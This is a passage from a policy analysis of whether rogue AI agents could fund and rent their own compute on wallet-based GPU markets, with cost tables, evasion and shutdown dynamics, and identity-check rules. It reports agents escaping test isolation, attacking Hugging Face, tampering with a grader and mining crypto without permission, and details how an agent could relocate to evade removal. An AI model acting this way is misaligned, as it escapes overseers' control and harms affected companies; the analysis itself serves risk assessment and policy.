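V is the number of tokens the agent writes per month, in millions, p<sub>out</sub> and p<sub>in</sub> are the hosted prices per million output and input tokens, and r is the number of tokens the agent reads for each one it writes. The table uses r = 10. The hosted price for Qwen3.8-27B comes from Doubleword, which offers a discount to customers who don't need an immediate answer, and the price for Mistral Large 4 comes from Mistral.

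| | Qwen3.8-27B | Mistral Large 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Rent per month | $350 | $22,900 |
| Hosted price per million tokens, input and output | $0.35 and $2.25 | $0.70 and $2.10 |
| Break-even volume, in output tokens per month | 61 million | 2.5 billion |
| Average output speed needed | 23 tokens a second | 960 tokens a second |

One busy agent can break even with the small model, but it would have to write at the card's top speed for about 40% of the month and spend some of the remaining time reading. *Qwen3.8-27B* (Narahari, 2026) puts the break-even point at 460 million output tokens a month, but that figure is for an H100 at $2.04 an hour, which costs over four times as much as a 4090.

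With the large model, the agent would need about 19 conversations running day and night at 50 tokens a second each to break even. A company with many agents might manage that. A single agent that wrote 50 tokens a second without a break would pay Mistral about $1,200 a month, a small fraction of $22,900. The bill would fall to around $450 if nine-tenths of the agent's input were text that Mistral had recently processed, which it bills at a lower cached rate.

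In exchange, the agent depends on the host's gateway unless other companies offer the same model. Artificial Analysis lists ten services for Qwen3.8-27B and 29 for GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that scores 32 and comes from the Chinese company Z.ai. For Mistral Large 4, it lists only Mistral, so an agent that Mistral refused would have to change models or pay for its own GPUs.

### Spare copies, reloading and saved state

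Lin and Zhang calculate that if three machines are each available 90% of the time, at least one is available 99.9% of the time. They add that real failures are correlated, so the true figure is lower. Three copies of the small model cost about $1,050 a month, and three of Mistral Large 4 cost $69,000.

A cheaper approach is to keep one GPU server and rent another when it fails. At one gigabit a second, downloading the small model's 17.5 GB of weights to the new server takes a little over two minutes, and downloading the large model's 590 GB takes 79 minutes. Renting the new server for that time costs about 2 cents for the small model and $41 for the large one.

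Because reloading costs little, the agent could save money by renting interruptible capacity. Sarı finds that GPUs of the H100's generation cost 46% less when the owner can take them back at any time, which would cut the large model's rent to about $12,300. If the agent lost its server once a day, it would spend about 40 hours a month reloading, or 5% of the time.

That assumes a replacement is available. In Sarı's November catalogue, 57% of RTX 4090 listings were marked available, compared with 30% for the H100. Those figures count listings of every kind, but a large model needs eight GPUs in one place. Narahari's self-hosting guide describes the supply of H200s on Akash as thin and advises checking that a full server exists before planning around it. Akash arranges its H200s through a request form, so renting them is less automatic than bidding for smaller GPUs.

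The agent's records cost little to protect. A million tokens of notes and conversation take up only a few megabytes as text, and a new copy of the model can rebuild the KV cache by rereading that text. The operator also needs a small server to store the records, run the control program and order a new GPU after a failure. Two such servers from different companies might cost $20 a month in total. With these servers and two rented RTX 4090s, a fairly resilient agent with a small model costs about $720 a month, excluding outside tools.

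### How far these models trail the closed ones

A weaker model earns the agent less, but the best open-weight models have recently been close to the closed ones. yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* compares release dates and finds that GLM-5.2, the leading open model in June 2026, was 3.4 months behind GPT-5.4, the closed model it matched. The widest gap on record was 9.8 months.

Few agents could afford to host the current leader, Kimi K3.1 Pro. Of the models with about a trillion parameters, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro scores highest, at 30, just below GLM-5.3, the successor to the model that matched GPT-5.4. If MiMo-V2.6-Pro is about as good as GLM-5.2, it is roughly eight months behind the closed models in November 2026. Mistral Large 4, at 26, is probably further behind. The closed models have kept improving too, and on October 28 Artificial Analysis announced that Google's Gemini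 4 Carbon had taken first place on the index.

The small model, Qwen3.8-27B, scores 20 in Artificial Analysis's testing, less than half as much as Kimi K3.1 Pro, and only when set to reason at length. Long reasoning takes time at 58 tokens a second, and a 4-bit copy may do slightly worse than the version tested.

Small differences in reliability compound over a long task. A model that gets 99.5% of its steps right completes 100 steps without an error 61% of the time, compared with 13% for a model that gets 98% right. An agent that can detect and correct its mistakes will do better than this, but stronger models are also better at correcting mistakes.

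### What agents have earned

AI agents have earned little in experiments with lawful work. In 2025, Anthropic let its model Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month, while people restocked the shelves. The shop started with about $1,000 and lost roughly a fifth of it, partly because Claude gave discounts too freely and sold some goods below cost. In a second trial later that year, newer models largely avoided weekly losses.

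The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI published in October 2025, tested agents on 240 real freelance projects in fields such as design, architecture and data analysis. Human evaluators accepted 2.5% of the best agent's work. At the prices human freelancers had charged, the accepted projects were worth about $1,700 out of a possible $144,000. That would pay for almost five months of an RTX 4090, or a little over two days of eight H100s. But no client paid the agents, and an agent outside a test would also have to find customers and persuade them to hire it.

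Both experiments used models that are now at least a year old, so current agents would probably earn more. But most of the agents tested ran on leading closed models. An agent running Qwen3.8-27B would have to compete for the same freelance work against agents with much better models, whose operators may pay less per token.

An agent could also sell its GPU's spare capacity. At the rate that Lin and Zhang's network pays GPU owners, $0.056 per million output tokens, a card that produced 1,600 tokens a second all month would earn about $235. The rent is $350 a month, so the agent would lose money even at full use. The business makes sense for people who already own a card and pay only for electricity.

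Crypto speculation has produced much larger amounts. The best-known case is Truth Terminal, an AI account on X that the researcher Andy Ayrey created in 2024. The investor Marc Andreessen gave it $50,000 in bitcoin that summer. In October, an anonymous person launched a crypto token called GOAT, and the account promoted it. The tokens people had sent to the account's wallet were soon worth more than $1 million.

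A million dollars would rent eight H100s for more than three and a half years at November 2026 prices. But the money came from a donation and from buyers who hoped GOAT's price would rise, and the token later lost more than 90% of its peak value. Thousands of other crypto tokens with an AI theme never made their promoters rich, so one famous success is weak evidence of what an agent can expect to earn. Truth Terminal also had a person, Ayrey, who looked after its wallet and reviewed its posts.

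## The claim that open GPU markets are already enough for a rogue agent

In September 2026, the investor Haseeb Qureshi argued that a rogue agent could already find what it needs on crypto infrastructure. He said it could keep and spend money through a self-custodial wallet, whose keys no company holds, and rent machines from permissionless GPU clouds such as NEAR, Akash and io.net.

Such wallets exist, and Akash does rent machines to anyone who has one. But a list of services shows only what is for sale. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, applies a stricter standard to "rogue replication", a scenario it described in November 2024. In METR's definition, AI systems must be able to acquire and maintain the resources they need to operate independently of humans, and to prevent others from shutting those resources down. Qureshi's examples are mostly about acquiring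 resources.

His conclusion holds only if an agent has a model it can install on a rented machine, an income, a seller that accepts it as a customer, enough GPUs, and a way to keep running after someone notices it. The number of GPUs needed depends on whether the concern is one agent on a gaming card or a population of thousands.

### A model to install

An agent built on a closed model would have to steal its own weights before it could load them onto a rented GPU. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body, treats obtaining weights as one of four separate areas in its self-replication tests, alongside obtaining computing power, copying the model onto it, and staying there.

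Running stolen weights could also take a lot of hardware. Developers generally don't publish the size of their leading models, but one with 10 trillion parameters would take up 5,000 GB at 4 bits each. That would nearly fill the GPU memory of eight servers with eight H100s each. SemiAnalysis's reviewers couldn't rent even one H100 on Akash.

An agent that switches to an open-weight model doesn't need to steal any weights. Its control program could download the new model and give it the old model's notes and instructions. But a different model would then be making the decisions. If the old model went rogue because of something in its training, the replacement would not have had that training and might refuse to continue after reading the notes. It would probably also be less capable.

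Someone creating a rogue agent could avoid these difficulties by starting with an open-weight model. AISI reports that people can cheaply remove such a model's trained refusals, and that its developer can't repair weaknesses in copies hosted by others. Qureshi's claim is therefore more plausible for an agent that somebody releases on purpose than for a leading closed model that escapes from its developer.

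### An income

A wallet lets an agent hold money, but the agent still has to earn it. Qu and colleagues describe four levels of independence. At the first, a person pays for the agent. At the second, the agent covers its own costs but depends on one host. At the third, it copies itself to new machines faster than others can remove it. At the fourth, it also revises its own strategy and code as conditions change. They argue that even the fourth level is possible in the near term with existing technology. Yet they find only limited evidence that agents can support themselves for long in realistic conditions, and they warn that an agent's attempts to improve itself can break what already worked.

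One example given for this claim is an agent that wrote more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, or roughly ten cents a post. At that rate, it would make about $870 a month, more than the roughly $720 a month that a small model with a spare GPU costs. But one week is weak evidence of a steady income, and the money came through a publishing platform that could close the account.

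Even a steady $870 a month would pay for only slow growth. The agent would have $150 left over each month, so it would need almost five months to save one month's costs for a new copy. The number of copies would grow only if each survived for about five months on average before anybody shut it down. An agent that started copies with less money in reserve could multiply faster, but more of the copies would fail after a bad week.

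A human backer could speed this up. Qu and colleagues expect that the first self-funding agents will probably share their income with their developers, because that gives developers a reason to build them. In one version, all the copies use a wallet that the developer also controls, so the developer can cut off their funds. A human backer would also give investigators a person to look for.

A rogue agent might earn more from crime than from writing blog posts, but crime would give victims and police a reason to trace the money and stablecoin issuers a reason to freeze it.

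### A seller that accepts the agent

Access is the best-supported part of Qureshi's claim, mainly because Akash's marketplace accepts any wallet.

The other two examples, io.net and NEAR, give the claim less support. io.net is another marketplace for GPUs that belong to many owners. NEAR is a general-purpose blockchain, and its associated AI business sells access to models. These descriptions don't show whether a wallet is all a customer needs. If customers have to go through a company's gateway, the company can refuse them, as Chutes can.

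An agent with crypto may not need to rent a GPU. Qu and colleagues point out that some companies that sell access to models, including OpenRouter, accept crypto. Buying access would be cheaper for most agents than hosting a model, but the company could cut them off.

### Enough GPUs

About 400 of the roughly 1,000 GPUs on Akash in 2025 were idle on average. An agent running a small model needs only one or two, so a shortage of GPUs is unlikely to stop it for long, even if it sometimes has to wait for a bid.

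A large population, such as 1,250 copies of a model the size of Mistral Large 4, would need 10,000 H100s. That is ten times Akash's entire 2025 fleet and about 25 times the idle part. At Akash's average price in early November 2026, renting them would cost about $20 million a month, more than six times what all of Akash's customers spent in 2025. An order that large would push up prices long before anyone could fill it. It would also be easy to notice, because Akash's orders and leases are public.

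Dispersed, Salad and Chutes appear to have more machines than Akash, but all three require customers to have accounts, so an agent can't rent from them with only a wallet.

Most rentable data-centre GPUs belong to much larger businesses. CoreWeave is the largest neocloud, a cloud company that specialises in renting out AI chips, that Asianet Newsable covers. Its revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was $2.58 billion, about 820 times what Akash's customers spent in all of 2025. It also had $104.2 billion in unfilled orders, about ten years of revenue at the current rate. CoreWeave can identify the companies that sign contracts of that size.

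This concentration is the main reason to think governments and companies could keep rogue agents from using most GPUs. A fairly small number of owners could refuse customers they can't identify. Manufacturers and resellers could track new chips more closely, and the untracked ones would become a smaller share of the total as they aged. Rogue agents would also have to outbid legitimate businesses, which have more money and use each GPU more efficiently by serving many customers at once.

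The opposing argument is that a great many GPUs, including gaming cards in homes as well as data-centre chips, already belong to owners whom nobody tracks. Some countries might keep looser rules to attract business. Removing the last few percent of the supply would require drastic steps, such as confiscating gaming cards, which few governments would take before a rogue agent had done serious harm.

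These two views are compatible, because rogue agents could lose access to nearly all the world's GPUs and still find enough to keep a few copies running. Whether that matters depends partly on how fast AI development continues elsewhere. While AI companies train new models with vastly more hardware, a few rogue copies would fall further behind each year. If governments slowed AI development, rogue agents wouldn't have to slow down and might catch up. A government able to enforce such a slowdown could also put heavy pressure on GPU sellers, but finding every small rogue agent may be harder than supervising a few large companies.

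### Doing the work without help

AISI uses the RepliBench benchmark to test whether models have the necessary skills. Its tasks include passing the identity checks that financial services require and buying computing power from a cloud provider. AISI reports results over time for 11 of its 20 evaluations, covering both open-weight and closed-weight models. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models had success rates above 60%.

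According to AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, the five best models in the third quarter of 2025 did best at the stages that involved obtaining money and computing power. They struggled to copy themselves onto new machines and keep access to them. Open GPU markets therefore help most with a stage the models were already relatively good at. These markets also help somewhat with copying, since Akash will run any standard container, but an ordinary cloud will too.

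The later stages are also where failure costs most, because an agent that loses its last working copy can't try again.

AISI ran these tests in controlled, simplified environments and judged that the models were unlikely to succeed in the real world. It added that even a perfect score wouldn't prove that a model could replicate itself or would try to spontaneously. But the tested models are now more than a year old, and the scores had been rising quickly.

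METR reached a similar judgement in late 2025, when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It estimated, with wide uncertainty, that the model could complete tasks that take a human expert 2 hours 42 minutes about half the time. METR calls this task length the model's time horizon. Under the fastest growth it considered plausible without a break in the trend, METR projected that models' time horizons could reach 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. It considered even 20 hours too short for rogue replication.

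One of METR's examples of a task that takes an expert more than 20 hours is setting up language model inference that keeps working when hardware fails. An agent running on rented GPUs would need almost exactly this setup. METR expected models to fail at such tasks more than half the time over the following six months, and it called rogue replication in that period "very unlikely". Part of its reasoning was that agents do worse in messy real situations than on benchmarks. Agents that could solve hour-long programming problems still made catastrophic mistakes when stocking a vending machine or organising a small party.

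METR's forecast relied on assurances from OpenAI that METR hadn't independently verified, and OpenAI had to approve the published text. The forecast's six months ended in spring 2026, so it doesn't cover models released since. It also concerns only what an agent could do alone. A person who released an agent on purpose could set up reliable inference beforehand, and the agent would only have to maintain it.

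METR's next assessment, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), covers agents inside AI companies, using the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concludes that these agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments, meaning groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them highly robust against security measures and monitoring. METR expected this to change substantially within months.

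The "very unlikely" and "plausibly" judgements concern different things, so the move from one to the other is less of a reversal than it looks. An agent working inside an AI company already has GPUs, weights and permissions around it, so it can start a rogue deployment without earning money or renting a machine. The 2026 finding on robustness is more relevant to Qureshi's claim, because an agent on rented GPUs would also need robustness. The participating companies could withdraw without public notice and remove confidential details, so the published evidence may somewhat favour them.

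### After somebody notices

When a provider on Akash closes an agent's lease, the agent can often have a small container running elsewhere within minutes. Anyone trying to shut it down then has to find the new container, identify its provider and persuade that provider to act, which would normally take hours or days. If providers closed one lease at a time, a small agent with a surviving control program and a funded wallet could keep relocating indefinitely.

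Larger models lose much of this advantage because they take longer to reload and need scarcer servers. A larger population is also easier to find, since every copy leaves a trail of payments and network traffic that investigators can compare. If all the copies use the same wallet or software, discovering one may expose the rest. Investigators could also have the agent's money frozen and wait for its deposits to run out.

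This is why METR stresses adversarial conditions, in which fraud investigators or police are looking for the agent. Moving a container once is routine, but moving it every week while people study the previous moves requires judgement, and the agent has to avoid serious mistakes every time.

### Agents that are supposed to pay their own way

Automaton, open-source software by the developer Sigil Wen, is the project that most resembles what Qureshi describes. In its published description, Wen promises an agent that runs continuously, improves and copies itself, and has no human operator. He writes that "if it cannot pay, it stops existing."

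Wen claimed in a February interview that thousands of agents were already running on their own and upgrading themselves, according to TBPN Digest's summary, *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026). Wen also said that they were competing for income on prediction markets and by selling software, and that some used up $1,000 in server credits within minutes.

The last detail is weak evidence that an agent can fund itself, because it shows only that an agent can spend money on computing quickly. An agent that used up $1,000 in ten minutes would have to earn $6,000 an hour to keep going. The number of agents running is not much better evidence, since it doesn't measure how many earn more than they cost.

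The agents also depend on a person. In an update to the project's description, Sigil writes that he bought more servers for Conway Cloud, the hosting service connected with Automaton. An agent there may pay its own bill, but the operator can still switch off its machine. Unless the agent can move to other hosts, it reaches at most the second of Qu and colleagues' levels.

Wen argues that the project is good for safety because it is better to build autonomous AI openly than in private. Outsiders can study open-source agents and see how they fail, but anyone who wants an agent that is harder to stop can also start from the same code.

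Autonomys' *An AI Agent That Manages Its Own Compute and Remembers Itself* describes a smaller demonstration, in which an agent uses Secret Network's confidential virtual machines and stores its memory on Autonomys' network. The agent is a proof of concept by the Secret Network team, and the article promotes its publisher's storage. The demonstration shows that software can connect two blockchain services, but people designed and built the system.

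Neither project is a clear case of an agent renting its own computing power unaided. An agent with a funded wallet and a tool for placing orders can rent a server, and some probably do so every day for their owners. A rogue agent would also have to find the money, decide to rent, and recover when a host removed it, all without help.

*Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, October 2026) listed breaking into other systems and breaking out of a test environment among the things AI agents had already done. It classed full escape as still hypothetical, though perhaps not far off, which suggests that no well-known case existed by then. But an agent that somebody released on purpose, and that paid its rent without harming anyone, might never attract attention. The lack of a known case is therefore better evidence against large rogue populations than against a few small agents.

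### Renting and stealing

Some ordinary GPU rental companies, like decentralized markets, require little more than an email address and a way to pay, and they may have better hardware. Such a company can ban a customer from all its machines at once, which nobody can easily do on Akash, but the customer can then try a competitor. Closing Akash to rogue agents would therefore achieve little if dozens of ordinary companies vetted their customers just as lightly.

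An agent could also take computing power without paying for it. In September 2026, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and Safe Superintelligence, wrote that neoclouds have limited cybersecurity and that the next agents to go rogue successfully will "try taking over a neocloud to run more copies", as Asianet Newsable reports. He urged neoclouds to strengthen their defences and asked developers of strong cybersecurity models to help. The head of the security company Palo Alto Networks offered assistance. The neoclouds CoreWeave and Nebius already advertise a range of protections, but their advertising doesn't show how well those protections would withstand an attack by capable agents.

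Companies in this part of the industry do get hacked. *Cybersecurity Monday* (Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues, 2026) lists several breaches from the weeks before November 30. Hackers breached Lightning AI, which rents out computing for AI development, and Fireworks, which hosts open-weight models. The Fireworks breach also affected customers such as Uber. The hosting company Railway lost users' API keys. The list doesn't attribute these breaches to AI agents, so it supports Sutskever's view of the defences more than his prediction about the attackers.

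The evidence that agents can break into computer systems is stronger. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated for a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that the agents ran code on dozens of its servers and gained full control of one. They also tried to break into the system that graded their performance. The attack shows agents gaining unauthorised control of a company's machines, a skill they would need to steal GPUs and run more copies of themselves, but it doesn't amount to such a theft.

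Agents can also misuse hardware they already have. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* describes how ROME, an agent developed by Alibaba-linked researchers, mined cryptocurrency without permission on GPUs meant for its training.

IBTimes UK quotes a September prediction by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the whole internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. A botnet would suit control programs better than a large model, because most hijacked machines would lack powerful GPUs and fast connections to one another. An agent trying to run copies of a large model would gain more from a neocloud.

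| | Wallet-based GPU market | Ordinary rental with light checks | Stolen computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to the agent | Rent | Rent | No rent |
| Servers with linked GPUs | Scarce | More common | Many, if the victim is a neocloud |
| Who has a reason to look for the agent | Few people while it pays and harms nobody | The company, if it receives complaints | The victim |
| How the agent loses its machines | A provider closes the lease, or the deposit runs out | The company closes the account | The victim regains control |

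Renting and stealing GPUs differ most in the owner's incentives. A provider who receives rent every six seconds has little reason to investigate a customer who causes no trouble. A company that loses control of its GPUs loses income and perhaps customers, so it has a strong reason to find out what happened. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack on July 16, and by July 21 OpenAI had publicly linked it to its own agents. A thief might therefore get many more GPUs than a paying customer but keep them for a much shorter time, unless it could lock the owner out or stay hidden.

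Stealing compute also takes different skills from renting it, and in 2026 there is more convincing public evidence that agents can break into computers than that they can earn a steady income. A poorly defended neocloud is therefore a more serious concern than Akash when the threat is a large rogue population. The markets Qureshi discusses matter more when the threat is a small agent that can pay for its own compute, which better security at neoclouds would not stop.

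## Whether identity rules can reach a market without an operator

A GPU owner who receives rent on time has little reason to ask who is paying it. A government could require owners to identify their customers, as banks must. The main plan of this kind is *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a rule proposed by the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. It would require American cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers.

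Commerce had in mind foreign hackers, rather than rogue agents, who rent American servers, attack from them and move to new ones before investigators catch up. Some hackers rent through foreign resellers, who may keep no record of their customers. The Record's *Know-your-customer executive order facing stiff opposition from cloud industry* adds that a rented server gives a hacker an American internet address, and that the National Security Agency is not allowed to monitor American networks. An agent that moved from host to host would cause investigators much the same trouble.

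### Who counts as a provider

The proposal covers "infrastructure as a service", including free trials, which it defines as processing, storage or networks on which customers can run software "that is not predefined". Akash's and Dispersed's containers fit this definition, as do Golem's virtual machines. Render's original service probably doesn't, because the customer supplies only a scene. Chutes sells both kinds of service, since customers can either send prompts to a model it has loaded, which is predefined software, or deploy their own code.

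A provider is any "United States person" who offers such a service. United States persons include citizens, permanent residents, companies organised under US law and anyone located in the country. The definition has no minimum size, so on a literal reading a student in Ohio who rents out one RTX 4090 through Akash's Homenode is a provider. A foreign subsidiary of an American company is not a provider.

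A reseller holds an account with a provider to resell its computing. American resellers count as providers themselves. Foreign resellers don't, so their American supplier would have to make them check their customers' identities, and drop any reseller it knew had failed to fix a problem. This requirement could indirectly cover some machines on Akash. If a foreign firm rented servers from an American cloud company and offered them on Akash, the cloud company would have to make the firm check its customers' identities.

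### What a provider would have to do

1. Find out whether the customer is a US person, and whether the same is true of anyone who controls the customer or owns at least 25% of it.
2. Collect each foreign customer's name, address, email, phone number and payment details, including any crypto wallet address, and log the internet addresses from which the customer manages the account.
3. Verify the identity before opening the account, using documents or other evidence, and decide in advance when to refuse or close an account that fails.
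4. Keep the records for two years after the account closes or the customer last uses it.
5. Certify to Commerce every year that the checks are up to date.

Americans are exempt, but a provider must use "reasonable due diligence" to check anyone who claims to be American, so in practice nobody could rent with only a wallet.

Under the proposal, a customer is either a natural person or an organisation, and a rogue agent acting for itself is neither. A provider that followed the rule would therefore have to find a person behind the account. But if an American released an agent on purpose and rented the server in their own name, the exemption would apply.

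Providers would also have to report any foreign customer who trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. An agent that rents a GPU for inference isn't training a model, so it wouldn't trigger a report.

The proposal doesn't appear to have become binding by late 2026. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an AI policy database entry, lists it as not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. The checks on a provider's own customers rest on an executive order from January 2021, but the training reports and the foreign reseller rules rest on a 2023 order on AI that President Trump revoked in January 2025.

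### Remote access to chips

Since then, Congress has focused on China. The US requires a licence to ship advanced AI chips there, but a Chinese company can often rent the same chips in a third country. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility* (2026) explains that export controls don't generally cover such rentals. Cloud companies have relied on this understanding for nearly twenty years, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026).

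This debate concerns far more computing than any decentralized market has. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a policy brief, cites reports that Chinese customers could be renting the equivalent of 670,000 H100s, hundreds of times Akash's 2025 fleet.

According to the law firm Miller & Chevalier, the earlier AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was partly meant to restrict China's use of offshore data centres. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* concluded that the rescission would leave no US export control on renting out cloud servers.

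The Remote Access Security Act would let Commerce write new controls where use of an item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy, according to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. The House of Representatives passed it 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026, eeNews Europe reports. The Senate had not voted on it by July 30. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that congressional leaders cleared three other chip bills for the annual defence bill in early December. Senator Elizabeth Warren said one of their aims was to tag exported chips to show which country they go to. Such tags might help officials find a machine, but not identify the customer using it.

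The House and Senate versions would affect small GPU owners differently. IAPS explains that the Senate text covers only infrastructure services and only customers linked to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. The House text appears to include finished software services too, so it might cover Chutes' API. Freshfields notes that the bill applies to owners who know, or negligently fail to notice, that a foreign person is using the item remotely. Someone who joined a marketplace to rent to strangers could easily fall under that standard.

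The Commerce Department would decide which chips to cover. It could limit the controls to data-centre GPUs or also include some gaming cards, as the US has restricted sales of one such card, the RTX 4090, to China since 2023. Owners can't reliably turn away forbidden customers without knowing who they are, so some would start checking identities even if the rule didn't mention identity checks.

The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 requires hosting services, including cloud hosts, to give people a way to report illegal content, with no exemption for small companies. But it doesn't require hosts to verify the identity of everyone who rents a server.

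### Who could carry the duty

Commerce wrote its proposal for companies that open accounts, collect payment and run machines. A decentralized market divides these jobs among several parties.

The hardware owner best fits the definition of a provider, because the owner supplies the computing, receives the rent and can end the job. The proposal defines an account as "a formal business relationship", and even a two-hour lease to an unknown wallet probably qualifies, because the lease sets a price and terms and the blockchain records every payment. Enforcement is harder, because owners who are neither American nor in the United States fall outside the rule, and officials would have to find the others one by one. Commerce evidently wasn't thinking of hardware owners when it estimated that the rule would affect between 25 and 1,837 businesses, since it took the upper figure mainly from a count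 of American telecommunications resellers.

Gateway companies are much easier to regulate. Overclock Labs, which rents machines for Akash Console's customers, is a US company and would probably count as a reseller. Chutes Global Corp. is a Delaware company and would be covered at least when it rents out machines. The Render Network Foundation is registered in the Cayman Islands and might escape the rule, but the American GPU owners on Dispersed would not. The simplest solution would be for a gateway to check each customer once on behalf of all these owners. The proposal lets a pure reseller adopt its supplier's checks but doesn't let small suppliers adopt a gateway's, although a final rule could. Customers who rent through their own wallets would still bypass the gateway.

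The protocol's developers would be harder to include, because publishing marketplace software isn't the same as offering computing, particularly when customers run the software themselves, as they do with Console Air. But if somebody keeps a key to Akash's marketplace program after the move to Solana, a law could require them to make the program accept orders only from wallets that an identity checker had approved. If nobody keeps a key, nobody could make that change.

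In November 2024, the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit ruled on code of that kind in a case about Tornado Cash, a service that mixes users' crypto to hide where it came from. The court held that the Treasury could not sanction the service's unchangeable smart contracts as property, because nobody can own them or exclude others from using them. Commerce's proposal relies on the same emergency powers law, but a GPU is plainly property, and its owner can exclude a customer by disconnecting it.

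Validators are poorly placed to check customers. Akash's validators see only wallet addresses, so someone else would have to tell them which ones to reject. The duty to check account holders would probably not apply to validators anyway, because users have no account with them. Still, a literal reading of the definition of infrastructure might cover the computers behind Ethereum and the Internet Computer, since anyone can run their own program on those networks.

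A stablecoin issuer doesn't sell computing, so the proposal doesn't cover it. But the GENIUS Act, a US law from July 2025 that takes effect by January 2027, requires licensed issuers to be able to freeze or seize stablecoins when lawfully ordered to. An issuer normally can't tell whether a payment is for a GPU, and customers can also pay with other crypto tokens, such as AKT, GLM or TAO. So issuers can help cut off a known agent's funds, but they can't identify everyone who rents a GPU.

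### The case for checking customers

Janet Egan and Lennart Heim made the best-known argument for identity checks in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023). They observe that a government loses most of its control over a chip once it is sold, whereas a provider can suspend access to a rented chip at any time and limit how much computing a customer gets. They propose that providers keep records and report high-risk customers, above a computing threshold that the government would adjust as AI advanced.

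*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) gives compute providers four roles: securing AI systems, keeping records, verifying what customers do, and enforcing rules. Large providers are well placed for all four. A person with one GPU at home could keep a record of customers and end a job, but could hardly analyse what dozens of strangers' programs were doing.

Egan and Heim were mainly concerned with companies training the most advanced models. A rogue agent uses far less computing power, so for rogue agents the argument for identity rules depends less on measuring use than on having someone to hold responsible. If every rental requires a verified person, an agent needs human help to get a machine, and investigators have somebody to question. A dishonest helper could still sign up, but would take on a legal risk that renting with only a wallet doesn't carry.

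### Cost to small providers

Commerce's estimates show that the expense would fall unevenly. A business would spend $11,246 to learn about the rule and design the checks, at least $6,601 a year on updates and certification, and about $39 to check each new account. The table compares these figures with a year's rent from the hardware at November 2026 prices, assuming customers rent it every hour of the year.

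| | One RTX 4090 | Server with eight H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Rent per year | $4,200 | $275,000 |
| Setting up the checks | 267% of a year's rent | 4% |
| Updates and certification each year | 157% of a year's rent | 2.4% |
| Checking one customer | 81 hours' rent | About 75 minutes' rent |

These costs are based on an operations manager and a lawyer doing the work, at $118 and $157 an hour. A home GPU owner would more likely use a cheap template or leave the market. Still, a check that costs more than three days' rent is too expensive for a lease that lasts an afternoon.

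Supporters can reply that a specialist company could check a customer once and issue a digital credential that every owner accepts, which would spread the $39 over hundreds of leases. A law could also exempt the smallest owners, which would protect hobbyists but leave open the part of the market that suits a small agent best.

### Privacy

The proposal would require providers to protect customers' records, for example with encryption, and limit access to them. A large company can do this reasonably well. On a decentralized market, customers might have to send copies of their passports to hundreds of strangers who rent out gaming computers. Some lawful customers, such as journalists or political dissidents, also have good reasons not to tell a provider who they are.

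The same kind of credential would also reduce this problem, because the checker would keep the documents and the GPU owner would learn only that the customer had passed. But the checker would be a new central party that could refuse people, which many users of these markets want to avoid. Heim and colleagues add that providers can monitor heavy use without reading customers' data, because ordinary technical records often show whether a job is training or inference and how much computing it uses. Such records would do little to distinguish a rogue agent from a lawful one running the same model.

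### Moving abroad

Several companies and groups commenting on an earlier version of the plan in 2021 expected determined criminals to get around identity checks. Others warned that threatened restrictions on foreign customers would send business to companies outside the United States. Decentralized markets strengthen this objection because they already connect customers and GPU owners from many countries.

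Egan and Heim propose persuading other governments to adopt similar rules. The Remote Access Security Act might also help, because it applies to items under US jurisdiction, which can include American-designed chips abroad. A large data centre in Malaysia that wants to keep buying Nvidia's chips has a strong reason to comply. Someone there with a secondhand RTX 4090 has much less to lose, and US officials are unlikely to pursue them over a single lease.

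### Thresholds

A computing threshold spares small customers from identity checks, but it can also miss every AI agent. The 2023 executive order used a provisional threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations for training a model. A server with eight H100s running at their full advertised speed would take about 400 years to perform that many. An agent running even a trillion-parameter model on such a server would use far less computing than the training runs the order was meant to find.

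Commerce's identity checks avoid this problem because they apply to accounts of any size, but that means they also cover every foreign student who rents a GPU for an evening. No threshold based on computing power can separate that student from an agent running a 27-billion-parameter model on the same card. Catching small agents this way therefore means checking a very large number of harmless customers.

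### What partial coverage could achieve

A rule could instead apply to the hardware that large models need, such as servers with eight linked data-centre GPUs. Their owners are mostly companies, and identity checks would cost them a small share of their revenue. An agent trying to run Mistral Large 4 anonymously would have fewer sellers to choose from and might have to use a weaker model. The main change would probably come at ordinary rental companies, not on Akash. Commenters told Commerce that cloud providers normally ask for an email address and a payment method, and these companies can ask for more without redesigning a marketplace.

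Records from even some of the owners would help investigators. Akash's public leases identify customers only by their wallets. If one owner has verified a customer, investigators can use that record to identify the person behind every other lease the same wallet paid for, including leases from owners who checked nothing. The logged internet addresses could also show where somebody was managing the job. These records would be most useful after an attack, when investigators know which lease to ask about, and would do little to expose an agent that nobody had a reason to investigate.

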